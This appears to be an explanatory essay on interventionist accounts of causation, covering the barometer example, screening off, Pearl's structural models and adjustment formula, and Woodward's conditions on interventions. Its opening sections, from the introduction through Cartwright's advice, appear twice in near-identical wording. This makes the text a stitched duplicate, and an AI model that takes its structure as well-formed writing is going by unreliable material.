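# Interventionist accounts of causation: how they separate causes from correlations, and where their direction in time comes from

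## Correlation, causation and the direction of time

Interventionism is a family of theories about what it means for one thing to cause another. Its standard example is the barometer. A falling reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not affect the weather. The reading and the storm are correlated because a drop in air pressure causes both. Interventionists use this contrast between observing a change and making it happen to distinguish causes from mere correlations.

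The theory also assumes that a push on the needle can change what happens afterwards but never what happened before. This is harder to explain than it looks, because the basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time. So we need to explain both how outside changes separate causes from correlations and why the effects of those changes lie in the future.

### Where correlations come from

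Two variables are correlated when learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Quite different arrangements can leave a correlation between X and Y in someone's data:

- **X causes Y.** Cold weather (X) goes with high heating bills (Y) because people turn the heating up.
- **Y causes X.** The number of fire engines at a fire (X) goes with the size of the blaze (Y). The engines don't feed the fire; big fires bring more engines.
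- **A common cause influences both.** In an example that Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, takes from the older literature, two residents of a dormitory fall ill on the same night. Neither infected the other. Both ate spoiled food at dinner.
- **Someone has selected cases by a collider**, which is a variable with two causes. Suppose half of a college's applicants have high marks, half are good athletes, and the two traits are independent. The college admits everyone with at least one of them. Among its students, all the non-athletes then have high marks, but only half the athletes do, so sport appears to harm study.
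- **Chance.** A gambler wins on the four evenings he wears a certain shirt and loses on the other three. The pattern belongs to a small sample and not to the underlying probabilities, so more evenings would probably wash it out.

Changing X from outside would change Y only in the first case. An adequate theory of causation has to distinguish that case from the others.

### Why regularity and probability fell short

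The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where things like the second always follow things like the first. Kistler, in *Metaphysics of Causation*, sets out the theory that later philosophers built on this definition. The cause must touch the effect in space and time, the effect must come later, and events of the effect's kind must regularly follow events of the cause's kind. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that night would then cause day. Similarly, if storms regularly follow a drop in a barometer's mercury, the theory counts the drop as their cause, and it has no obvious way to distinguish this regularity from the one between air pressure and storms. The theory also excludes some real causes, since smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it.

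Twentieth-century philosophers therefore loosened the requirement from "always" to "more probably". On the simplest version, C causes E if E is more probable given C than without it, or P(E | C) > P(E | not-C). Patrick Suppes, one of the main developers of such theories, illustrates the idea in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984) with old cholera data on 818 people. Of the 279 who were inoculated, 276 (99 percent) escaped the disease, compared with 473 (88 percent) of the 539 who were not.

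Inoculation very likely did help people escape cholera, but the figures show the same dependence in the other direction. Of the 749 people who escaped cholera, 37 percent had been inoculated, compared with only 4 percent of the 69 who caught it. Escaping the disease therefore raises the probability of inoculation, just as inoculation raises the probability of escape. Both relations are equivalent to P(C & E) > P(C) × P(E), which is unchanged when C and E are swapped. Probability-raising therefore cannot be used to distinguish a cause from its effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out. The barometer also still counts as a cause of the storm by this test.

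The barometer problem has a remedy, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named *screening off*. A third variable screens X off from Y if X makes no further difference to the probability of Y once we hold the third variable fixed. In an invented example, the air pressure drops on 200 of 1,000 days. On those 200 days, the barometer reads low 90 percent of the time and a storm follows 70 percent of the time. On the other 800 days, the barometer reads low by mistake 5 percent of the time and storms come 5 percent of the time. Overall, storms follow 58 percent of low readings and only 7 percent of the rest. But the correlation disappears once we hold pressure fixed. On days when the pressure drops, the chance of a storm is 70 percent whether or not the barometer reads low, and on the other days it is 5 percent either way.

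Suppes based his definition on this idea. An event is a *prima facie* cause of another if it occurs earlier and raises the other's probability. It is a spurious cause if some still earlier set of alternatives, such as "pressure dropped" and "pressure did not drop", screens it off from the effect. A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious. In the early 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good had developed a related theory that measured how strongly one event tends to cause another. Salmon notes that both men stipulate that causes come before their effects.

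The word "earlier" breaks the symmetry between inoculation and escape. It also keeps the screening test from classifying real causes as spurious, because intermediate steps screen off correlations too. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, then holding the tar fixed removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, and without the time clause smoking would count as a spurious cause.

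One of the two weak points in this is the choice of what to hold fixed. If people in the country smoke more, and city air is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking, smokers could have less cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright concluded in 1979 that one must hold fixed the other causes of the effect, apart from those that the supposed cause itself produces. I think most readers would accept that advice, but following it requires already knowing some causes.

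## Correlation, causation and the direction of time

Interventionism is a family of theories about what it means for one thing to cause another. The standard example is a barometer. A falling reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather. The reading and the storm go together because a drop in air pressure produces both. Interventionists use this contrast between watching the needle fall and making it fall to distinguish causes from mere correlations.

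The theory also takes for granted that a push on the needle can alter what happens afterwards but not what happened before. This is harder to explain than it looks, because the basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time. We therefore need to explain both how outside changes separate causes from correlations and why the effects of those changes lie in the future.

### Where correlations come from

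Two variables are correlated when learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Quite different arrangements can leave a correlation between X and Y in someone's data:

- X may cause Y. Cold weather (X) goes with high heating bills (Y) because people turn the heating up.
- Y may cause X. The number of fire engines at a fire (X) goes with the size of the blaze (Y), because big fires bring more engines.
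- A common cause may influence both. In an example that Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, discusses, two residents of a dormitory fall ill on the same night. Neither infected the other; both ate spoiled food at dinner.
- Someone may have selected the cases by a collider, which is a variable with two causes. Suppose half of a college's applicants have high marks, half are good athletes, and the two traits are independent. The college admits everyone with at least one of them. Among its students, all the non-athletes then have high marks but only half the athletes do, so sport appears to harm study.
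- It may be chance. A gambler wins on the four evenings he wears a certain shirt and loses on the other three. The pattern belongs to a small sample and not to the underlying probabilities, so more evenings would probably wash it out.

Changing X from outside would change Y only in the first case. An adequate theory of causation has to distinguish that case from the others.

### Why regularity and probability fell short

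The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where things like the second always follow things like the first. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* sets out the theory that later philosophers built on this definition. In that theory, a cause must touch its effect in space and time, the effect must come later, and events of the effect's kind must regularly follow events of the cause's kind. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that night would then cause day. Similarly, if storms regularly follow a drop in a barometer's mercury, the theory counts the drop as their cause. It has no obvious way to tell this regularity from the one between air pressure and storms. The theory is also too strict, since smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it.

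Twentieth-century philosophers therefore loosened the requirement from "always" to "more probably". On the simplest version, C causes E if E is more probable given C than without it (P(E | C) > P(E | not-C)). Patrick Suppes, a main developer of such theories, illustrated the idea with old data on 818 cholera cases in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984). Of the 279 inoculated people, 276 (99 percent) escaped the disease, compared with 473 (88 percent) of the 539 who were not inoculated.

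Inoculation very likely did help people escape cholera, but the figures show the same relation in reverse. Of the 749 people who escaped, 37 percent had been inoculated, compared with only 4 percent of the 69 who caught it. Escaping the disease therefore raises the probability of inoculation, just as inoculation raises the probability of escape. Both inequalities are equivalent to P(C & E) > P(C) × P(E), which stays the same when C and E are swapped. Probability-raising therefore cannot distinguish a cause from its effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out. It also still counts the barometer as a cause of the storm.

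The barometer problem has a remedy, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named *screening off*. A third variable screens X off from Y if, once we hold its value fixed, X makes no further difference to the probability of Y. Suppose the air pressure drops on 200 of 1,000 days. On those 200 days, the barometer reads low 90 percent of the time, and a storm follows 70 percent of the time. On the other 800 days, the barometer reads low 5 percent of the time, and a storm follows 5 percent of the time. Over the whole period, storms follow 58 percent of low readings and 7 percent of the rest. But on the days when the pressure drops, the chance of a storm is 70 percent whether or not the barometer reads low, and on the other days it is 5 percent either way, so the correlation disappears once we hold the pressure fixed.

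Suppes made this central to his definition. An event is a *prima facie* cause of another if it occurs earlier and raises the other's probability. A prima facie cause is spurious if some still earlier set of alternatives, such as "pressure dropped" and "pressure did not drop", screens it off, and genuine otherwise. The statistician I. J. Good had worked out a related theory in the early 1960s. Salmon notes that both men stipulate that causes come before their effects.

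The word "earlier" breaks the symmetry between inoculation and escape. It also keeps the screening test from rejecting real causes, because intermediate steps screen off causes from their effects too. If smoking causes cancer only by way of tar in the lungs, then holding the tar fixed removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, and without the time clause smoking would count as a spurious cause.

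One weak point is the choice of what to hold fixed. Suppose that people in the country smoke more, and that city air is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. Smokers could then have less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright concluded in 1979 that one must hold fixed the other causes of the effect, except those that the supposed cause produces. This advice is sound, but following it requires already knowing some causes.

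Fernandes, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation*, argues that even if causes precede effects by definition, we can still ask why we use that concept and not a similar one without the time clause. The choice can't be a convention like driving on the right, because a country can switch sides of the road, as Sweden did, but nobody could switch to deciding on present actions in order to secure past results. Kistler adds that the clause makes backward causation a contradiction in terms, although physicists still debate whether it is possible.

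### The interventionist idea

X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X from outside that can affect Y only through X and is unrelated to Y's other causes. If X and Y are correlated because of a common cause, the correlation disappears under an intervention on X, because X no longer varies with the common cause.

In the invented weather record, storms come on 180 days out of 1,000. If someone sets the barometer needle each morning by tossing a coin, storms will follow about 18 percent of the time, whether the reading is low or high. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x in this way, as opposed to observing that X is x.) This test works even if no one knows that air pressure is the common cause or measures it, whereas Suppes's test requires the common cause to be among the earlier events considered.

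Experimenters had long thought this way. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell wrote in their 1979 text on experimental design that causation implies that "by varying one factor I can make another vary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes the passage as typical of working scientists. In philosophy the idea goes back at least to Douglas Gasking in 1955. Georg Henrik von Wright's 1971 version tied causation to human action, as did Peter Menzies and Huw Price's agency theory of 1993. Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward dropped the human agent, so a gust of wind can intervene on a barometer just as a hand can, if it meets the conditions. Their definition contains causal words, so it does not reduce causation to anything simpler.

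### Russell's argument from physics

Whether an intervention can change the past is a separate question, and physics helps less with it than one would expect. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Bertrand Russell (1912) called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and argued that advanced sciences have no use for it. His example is a set of bodies moving under gravity. Given their positions and velocities at one instant, the equations fix their positions at every other instant, earlier or later. Nothing in the system can be called a cause or an effect; "there is merely a formula". The formula applies in both directions of time, so the future determines the past in the same sense as the past determines the future.

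Such equations also leave out the everyday idea of one thing pushing another. Fernandes imagines twenty-six billiard balls bouncing off one another. When ball A hits ball B, we say that A's motion caused B's. But Newton's laws link the state of all twenty-six balls at one time to their state at another, without singling out A and B.

Russell responded to the objection that we can affect the future but not the past. He argued that we call something an effect only if it comes later, so "we can have no effect upon the past" is a tautology. In his view, it doesn't follow that the past is independent of our present wishes. Those wishes arose from past conditions, so if our wishes had been different, the past would have been different too.

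Philosophers often restate Russell's point in terms of time-reversal invariance. A law is time-reversal invariant if, whenever it allows a process, it also allows the same process run backwards. For particles, running a process backwards means taking the positions in reverse order and reversing every velocity, as Craig Callender's *What Is 'The Problem of the Direction of Time'?* explains. For example, a film of two billiard balls colliding on a frictionless table, played in reverse, shows another collision that Newton's laws permit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*, a few fundamental laws are exceptions, since experiments in particle physics imply a violation of the symmetry. It is hard to see how so slight an asymmetry could explain why storms follow pressure drops.

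Russell claimed that the present determines the past just as much as it determines the future. Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, distinguish this two-way dependence from time-reversal invariance with the example of a law on which some quantity grows by one unit every second. The law is not time-reversal invariant, because it forbids the quantity to shrink. But if the value is 2 now, it was 1 a second ago and will be 3 a second from now. Farr and Reutlinger think two-way dependence makes a better argument against causes than time-reversal invariance does, because a law can allow both a process and its reverse while earlier states still produce later ones in each.

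Either way, the argument needs a further premise, that causation, if it exists, must appear in the fundamental laws. Most philosophers have declined to give up causes on that ground. Frisch (2020), in *Notes to Causation in Physics*, points out that Russell himself wrote in 1927 that "all science rests upon induction and causality", and Weaver (2025), in *Causation in Physics*, argues that some of the best physical theories cannot do without causation. Fernandes takes a middle position. Daffodils don't appear in fundamental physics, but nobody concludes that they don't exist, and causation may likewise belong to the world of large-scale things. That answer seems right as far as it goes, but if the laws don't make causation one-way, something else must.

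### Macrostates and entropy

Many large-scale processes run in only one direction. Heat flows from hot to cold, and the smell of coffee spreads through a room and never returns to the cup. Physicists describe such processes at two levels of detail. A microstate specifies the exact position and velocity of every particle in a system. A macrostate describes the system coarsely, in terms such as temperature, volume and pressure. Vast numbers of microstates fit any one macrostate.

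Entropy measures how many arrangements of a system's particles are compatible with its macrostate. If a box holds 100 gas particles and we note only which half each one occupies, exactly one arrangement has all of them on the left, while about 10²⁹ have fifty on each side. Particles that start on the left and move at random will almost certainly spread out, because there are so many more ways of being spread out. Entropy is therefore overwhelmingly likely to rise towards the future. This counting doesn't explain why entropy was lower in the past, so many physicists and philosophers add the Past Hypothesis, the postulate that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.

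### Causal direction and time orientation

The direction of causation involves two puzzles, and a theory may solve one without the other. Causal direction concerns which of two linked variables is the cause. Time orientation is the fact that causes come before their effects. Farr and Reutlinger observe that the first could hold without the second, since a world might have a clear difference between causes and effects and still contain some causes that come later than their effects.

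Immanuel Kant's example of a ball resting on a cushion shows that the direction of causation can be separate from the direction of time. The ball and the dent beneath it exist at the same time, so timing can't show which is the cause, but interventions can. Lifting the ball removes the dent, while pressing a dent into an empty cushion doesn't produce a ball. The same kind of test shows that air pressure moves the barometer and not the reverse. But it doesn't explain why changing the pressure today affects tomorrow's weather and not yesterday's. Rising entropy might help explain that, but it would be of little use in deciding whether the ball or the dent is the cause.

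## How a model tells observing from intervening

If a coin toss sets a barometer's needle, the reading no longer depends on the air pressure. Structural causal models use this idea to calculate the effects of interventions, so someone with the right model can predict the result of an intervention without performing it. Pearl's treatment of interventions builds on an early form of causal modelling that the biologist Sewall Wright devised in the 1920s, and on systems of structural equations that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

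### Equations, parents and noise terms

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how the variable depends on its direct causes, or *parents*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob, the gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high). Three other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the gas is connected, whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. The meat ends up raw (0), rare (1), medium (2) or well done (3). The equations are:

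- Gas level = Connected × Knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Cooked = Flame × Meat on

A structural equation always has the effect on the left. Whenever someone presses the igniter, the flame and the gas level have the same value, so "Gas level = Flame" is true as arithmetic. But it is wrong as a structural equation, because lighting a fire in the grill doesn't open the gas valve.

We draw a model's graph by putting an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Here the arrows run from the knob to the gas level, then to the flame, and then to the meat. The graph contains less information than the equations because it would look the same if the flame burned twice as high at every gas level. Which variables count as parents depends on what the model includes. If we left out the gas level, the knob would become a parent of the flame.

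The grill's equations are exact because they take some conditions for granted, such as a good supply of oxygen. Most models can't do that, so each variable also gets a noise term, which stands for all the influences that the model leaves out. The general form is

X = f(parents of X, U)

where U is the noise term and f is whatever function fits the case. Once we assign probabilities to the values of the noise terms, the equations determine the probabilities of all the other variables. (This assumes that the graph has no loops, so that no variable is its own indirect cause.)

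### Replacing an equation

Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism that could be disrupted without affecting the others, a property called modularity. A clogged burner, for example, changes how the flame depends on the gas but not how the meat depends on the flame.

Modularity allows a simple definition of an intervention. To set X to the value x, we replace the equation for X with X = x and keep all the other equations. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear and the arrows out of it stay. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls the result a "surgically modified" model. (Woodward's definition instead lists conditions that an outside cause of X must meet.)

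Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The equations then give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Now someone overrides the burner and holds the flame at 1, perhaps by lighting a little kerosene in the grill. We replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and solve the system again. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the change affects only variables downstream of the flame.

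The same operation defines the arrows. X is a parent of Y if intervening on X would change Y while other interventions hold all the remaining variables at some suitable values. The gas level, for example, is a parent of the flame because it makes a difference when somebody presses the igniter, even though it makes none when nobody does.

### The barometer in numbers

Take a stormier place than the one in the earlier weather record. The air pressure is low on 30 percent of days. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. A storm comes with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. As a structural model:

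- Pressure is low with probability 0.3.
- Reading = Pressure, except that the instrument errs with probability 0.1.
- A storm comes if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.8 (when the pressure is low) or below 0.1 (when it is not).

The instrument's errors and the random number are noise terms, independent of each other and of the pressure. The reading does not appear in the equation for the storm.

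Someone who merely looks at the barometer wants to know how likely a storm is given a low reading. A low reading can occur with low pressure or by mistake, so we add up the two cases:

P(reading low) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(reading low and storm) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223

P(storm | reading low) = 0.223 / 0.34 ≈ 0.66

For a high reading, the same steps give

P(storm | reading high) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.66 = 0.087 / 0.66 ≈ 0.13

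So the reading is a useful forecast. A storm is about five times as likely after a low reading as after a high one.

Now suppose that someone pushes the needle down. We replace the equation for the reading with Reading = low. The pressure is still low with probability 0.3, and the equation for the storm is the same as before, so

P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

This is the base rate, the share of all days that have storms. Pushing the needle up gives 0.31 as well.

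The gap between 0.66 and 0.31 arises entirely because an observed low reading is evidence of low pressure. Someone who sees a low reading should raise the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Pushing the needle down gives no information about the pressure, so the probability should stay at 0.3. Intervening on the pressure itself would change the probability of a storm, to 0.8 if we set the pressure to low and to 0.1 if we kept it from being low.

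### Predicting an intervention from observations

The calculation for do(reading low) used no experimental data. It used only the probabilities that someone could collect by watching the pressure, the barometer and the weather. The general rule is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all values z

For each value of Z, we find the probability of y among cases with X = x. We then average these probabilities, weighting each by how common that value of Z is in the whole population. An ordinary conditional probability averages the same probabilities but weights them by P(z | x), the share of each value of Z among cases where X happened to be x. The two averages differ when Z affects both X and Y.

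The example of smokers in the country and the city shows what this can do. Suppose half the population lives in each place, and 80 percent of country people smoke but only 20 percent of city people do. The invented risks of lung cancer are:

| | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 3% | 12% |
| Non-smokers | 1% | 10% |

Of all smokers, 4.8 percent get lung cancer (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12), compared with 8.2 percent of non-smokers (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10), so smoking looks protective. The adjustment formula gives both places equal weight, since half the population lives in each. If everyone smoked, 7.5 percent would get lung cancer, and if nobody did, 5.5 percent would. Smoking therefore raises the risk by two percentage points, which is also the difference within each place.

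The formula is only valid for the right choice of Z. Pearl's *back-door criterion* sets two conditions:

- Z contains no effects of X.
- Z blocks every path in the graph between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

Holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed blocks any path that runs through it. A collider blocks its path unless we hold the collider or one of its effects fixed. Adjusting for more variables can therefore make an estimate worse. Adjusting for tar in the lungs would hide the harm smoking does through tar, and adjusting for college admission would make sport look harmful to studying. Adjustment also requires data on each group. If no city people smoked, we would have no figure for smokers in the city to put into the formula.

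The back-door criterion is more exact than Cartwright's advice to hold fixed the other causes of the effect. It is also often less demanding, because we can leave out a cause of lung cancer that has no connection with who smokes. But we still need some causal knowledge to draw the graph.

The formula fails when a common cause goes unmeasured. Suppose nobody records the air pressure, so the data cover only barometer readings and storms. The barometer reads low on 34 percent of days, and storms follow 66 percent of low readings and 13 percent of high ones. These figures fit the true model, in which pushing the needle has no effect on storms. They fit equally well a model with no pressure variable, in which low readings cause storms and pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 66 percent. No amount of further observation of readings and storms would show which model is right.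 When pressure is missing from the model, its influence ends up in the noise terms of both the reading and the storm, which makes those terms correlated.

### Data that fit more than one structure

Ambiguity can remain even when the data cover every variable in the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability explains this with a pair of linear systems. With numbers filled in, the first is

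Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Here X affects Z in two ways, directly and through Y. But we can substitute the equation for Y into the equation for Z, which gives Z = X + 3(2X + U) + V = 7X + 3U + V. If we write W for 3U + V, we get another system:

Y = 2X + U

Z = 7X + W

Both systems have the same solutions for X, Y and Z, so they imply the same correlations. For example, if X is 1 and the noise terms U and V are 0, Y is 2 and Z is 7 in both. But read as structural models, they imply different causal effects. With Z = X + 3Y + V, an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by 3, from 7 to 10 in the example. With Z = 7X + W, the same intervention leaves Z at 7, because Y isn't a parent of Z. For an interventionist, the correct system is the one that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes Y.

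In the system without an arrow from Y to Z, the noise terms of Y and Z are correlated because W contains 3U, even if U and V are independent. A researcher who is sure that the model leaves out no common causes would expect independent noise terms, and could reject that system. But if a hidden factor raises both Y and Z, we should expect the noise terms to be correlated.

Independent noise terms don't always determine which causal graph is correct, either. In the barometer example, the data on all three variables also fit a chain in which the reading affects the pressure and the pressure affects the storm. Both graphs imply that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm, and with suitable probabilities both match the data exactly. But if the chain were correct, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.66. We reject the chain because we know how barometers work.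 With further assumptions about the form of the equations, we can sometimes use the noise terms to identify which variable is the cause.

Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities determine the graph, given some technical conditions, if we know the time order of the variables and assume that causes come first and that no common cause is missing. Experiments can identify the graph without the time order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, interventions can always identify the full graph when there are no hidden common causes, although an experimenter who can change only one variable at a time may have to intervene on all but one of them. When there are hidden common causes, the experimenter may have to change several variables at once.

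### What "if" means under an intervention

Interventionists explain causal claims through statements about what would happen if someone set X to a certain value. Philosophers call such statements *counterfactuals*, since they usually concern something that did not happen. Pearl uses a well-known pair of sentences to show how they differ from other uses of "if". Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". When we judge the first sentence, we take Kennedy's death as a known fact and ask who was responsible. For the second, we imagine history without Oswald's shot and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

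Similarly, if the barometer reading was high this morning, the pressure probably wasn't low. Given the numbers above, the probability is about 95 percent. But it doesn't follow that if someone had set the reading to high, the pressure wouldn't have been low. Philosophers call that inference *backtracking*, because it reasons from a supposed change in an effect back to its cause. Interventionist counterfactuals exclude it automatically, because replacing the equation for the reading removes the reading's connection to the pressure. David Lewis's theory, the main earlier account of counterfactuals, also excludes most backtracking, but does so by ranking possible worlds by their similarity to ours.

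Counterfactuals about a particular case also differ from predictions about an intervention, because we may already know how the case turned out. Pearl evaluates them in three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use what we know about the case to update the probabilities of the noise terms.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. *Prediction*: solve the modified equations.

Suppose the barometer read low yesterday and a storm came. To work out whether the storm would still have come if someone had set the reading to high, we first infer yesterday's conditions from this evidence. The pressure was about 97 percent likely to have been low, and the random influences on the weather were strong enough to bring a storm. Setting the reading to high changes nothing in the equation for the storm, so the storm would certainly still have come. The probability of a storm with a high reading is 0.13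 for someone who sees the reading, 0.31 for someone who is about to set it, and 1 for someone who asks what would have happened yesterday if it had been set to high.

Such questions can require more than the results of a perfect experiment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, 11 percent of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6 percent of those not exposed. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer. Would he have escaped it without the asbestos? If 6 percent of people get the disease in any case and another 5 percent get it only if exposed, the probability that he would have escaped is 5/11, or 45 percent. If instead 11 percent get it only if exposed and a different 6 percent get it only if *not* exposed, he would certainly have escaped. Both possibilities produce the same experimental results, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the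 exposure. A court therefore can't decide from the data alone whether asbestos "more probably than not" made the difference. It would need to know the equation for lung cancer, including how the noise term enters it.

The interventionist reading also differs from Lewis's theory when the "if" clause could be made true in several ways. Suppose that Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's theory, the claim "If X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because the most similar possible world in which X is between 1 and 3 is our own. On the interventionist reading it is false, because the result has to hold for every way of making the "if" clause true, and Y would not be 3 if X were set to 2. The interventionist verdict seems better for causal purposes, since someone who wanted Y to be 3 and knew only that X had to be between 1 and 3 would usually fail.

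Pearl's definition covers only "if" clauses that give variables definite values. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, objects that a theory of ordinary language must also cover clauses like "if the flame had been low or medium". Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended the definition to these clauses by requiring the result to hold under every intervention that would make the clause true. If a low flame makes the meat rare and a medium flame makes it medium, then "if the flame had been low or medium, the meat would have been rare or medium" is true, but "if the flame had been low or medium, the meat would have been medium" is false.

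Briggs showed that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B", can fail in this extension when B is itself an "if" statement. In the grill example, with everything on and the flame at 3, "If the flame were set to 3, then if the gas level were set to 2, the meat would be well done" is true, because setting the flame stops it from depending on the gas level. But "If the gas level were set to 2, the meat would be well done" is false, even though the flame is in fact at 3, because the flame would drop to 2 and the meat would be medium.

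The failure is limited, because the rule still works when B contains no further "if". It arises because a flame that happens to be high and a flame that someone holds high behave differently when the gas drops, and interventions are meant to capture that difference. But the failure makes it hard to combine interventions with Lewis's picture, because our own world should be at least as similar to itself as any other world is. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* therefore considers dropping the idea that these counterfactuals concern the nearest worlds.

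Briggs took the rules for what makes an "if" clause true, with a few changes, from the philosopher Kit Fine. Fine's theory of counterfactuals, also published in 2012, likewise requires the result to hold for every way in which the clause could be true. This requirement explains why "If Sue were to take her pills or the cyanide, she would get better" sounds false even if Sue would never take the cyanide. It also means that we can't always swap one "if" clause for a logically equivalent one. "Sue takes her pills" is equivalent to "Sue takes her pills with the cyanide or takes them without it", but only the longer clause requires the result to hold when she takes both.

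Embry, in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, replies that the requirement is too strict for ordinary speech. "If it had snowed yesterday, I would have gone skiing" may well be true, even though one way for it to have snowed is a hundred feet of snow, in which nobody would have gone skiing. Requiring the result to hold for only *some* way doesn't help, because "If it had snowed yesterday, I would not have gone skiing" would then also be true. Lewis's theory handles the case easily, because worlds with a moderate snowfall are more similar to ours than worlds with a hundred feet.

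Lewis's theory has trouble with a different example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang. A light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and off otherwise. Both are now up. "If switch A were down, the light would be off" is true, and so is the same claim about switch B. Lewis's theory makes both claims true only if the nearest worlds are ones where only one switch has moved. But then "If the switches were not both up, the light would be off" should also be true, and it isn't, because they might both be down. The requirement to check every way of making the if-clause true gets this right. However, Fine's and Briggs's rules also make "If switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" false, and most people judge that sentence true.

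Embry's example seems to me a good objection to the requirement as an account of everyday "if", but a much weaker objection to the interventionist account of causation. A causal model of skiing would include snow depth as a variable, and the causal claim would compare definite depths, such as none and eight inches. Interventionists also restrict their claims to the range of conditions in which the model holds, and a hundred feet of snow would be outside that range.

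## What counts as an intervention

Pearl defines an intervention on X as replacing the equation for X, but doesn't specify how to make the change. A real experimenter has to change X by some means, which may have other effects. Woodward's theory therefore sets conditions on whatever changes X, which it treats as another variable, I, in the causal graph. This variable might represent a hand moving a barometer needle, a coin toss that decides who gets a drug, or a gust of wind.

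### Woodward's four conditions

The definition is always relative to a possible effect. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so it overrides everything that used to influence X.
- M2: I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
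- M4: I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those that lie between X and Y.

The barometer from the last section shows why M1 is needed. Suppose storms come on 31 percent of days, and someone tries to set the needle each morning by tossing a coin, but on half the mornings the mechanism slips and the air pressure moves the needle as usual. Storms will then follow 45 percent of low readings and only 21 percent of high ones. The needle still seems to affect the weather because the pressure still partly controls it. If the coin had complete control, storms would follow 31 percent of both low and high readings.

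M2 rules out side routes. Suppose an experimenter gives a useless drug to half of a group of patients and nothing to the others. People who swallow a pill expect to feel better, and for some of them the expectation helps, so recovery will be more common among patients with the drug in their blood. Experimenters deal with this by giving the other patients a dummy pill, so that both groups have the same expectations. The same act can be an intervention with respect to one variable and not another. If expectations don't affect the liver, an experimenter could use the design without dummy pills to test whether the drug damages it.

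M3 deals with an experimenter who looks at the weather before setting the barometer. She alone moves the needle, and moving it does nothing to the weather, so she satisfies M1 and M2. But if she sets the needle low exactly when the pressure is low, storms will follow 80 percent of her low settings and 10 percent of her high ones. This is a problem for Menzies and Price's agency theory, which relied on free action to separate causes from correlations, because her choice may be as free as anyone's even though the air pressure influenced it.

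In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward states M4 as statistical independence between the intervention and Y's other causes, which excludes coincidental correlations between them. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin for each of six patients to decide who gets a drug, and the three who get it happen to be the three youngest. The coin tosses and the patients' ages do not affect each other, but a difference in recovery might still be due to age. The exception for causes between X and Y is necessary because an intervention can affect Y through them. An intervention that stops people smoking, for example, prevents cancer partly by reducing the tar in their lungs.

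Scientists call a natural event that meets these conditions a natural experiment.

The conditions also let us say how large an effect is. In given circumstances, the effect of changing X from one value to another is the difference between the values Y would take under the two interventions. Those circumstances might include whether someone is pressing the gas grill's igniter.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

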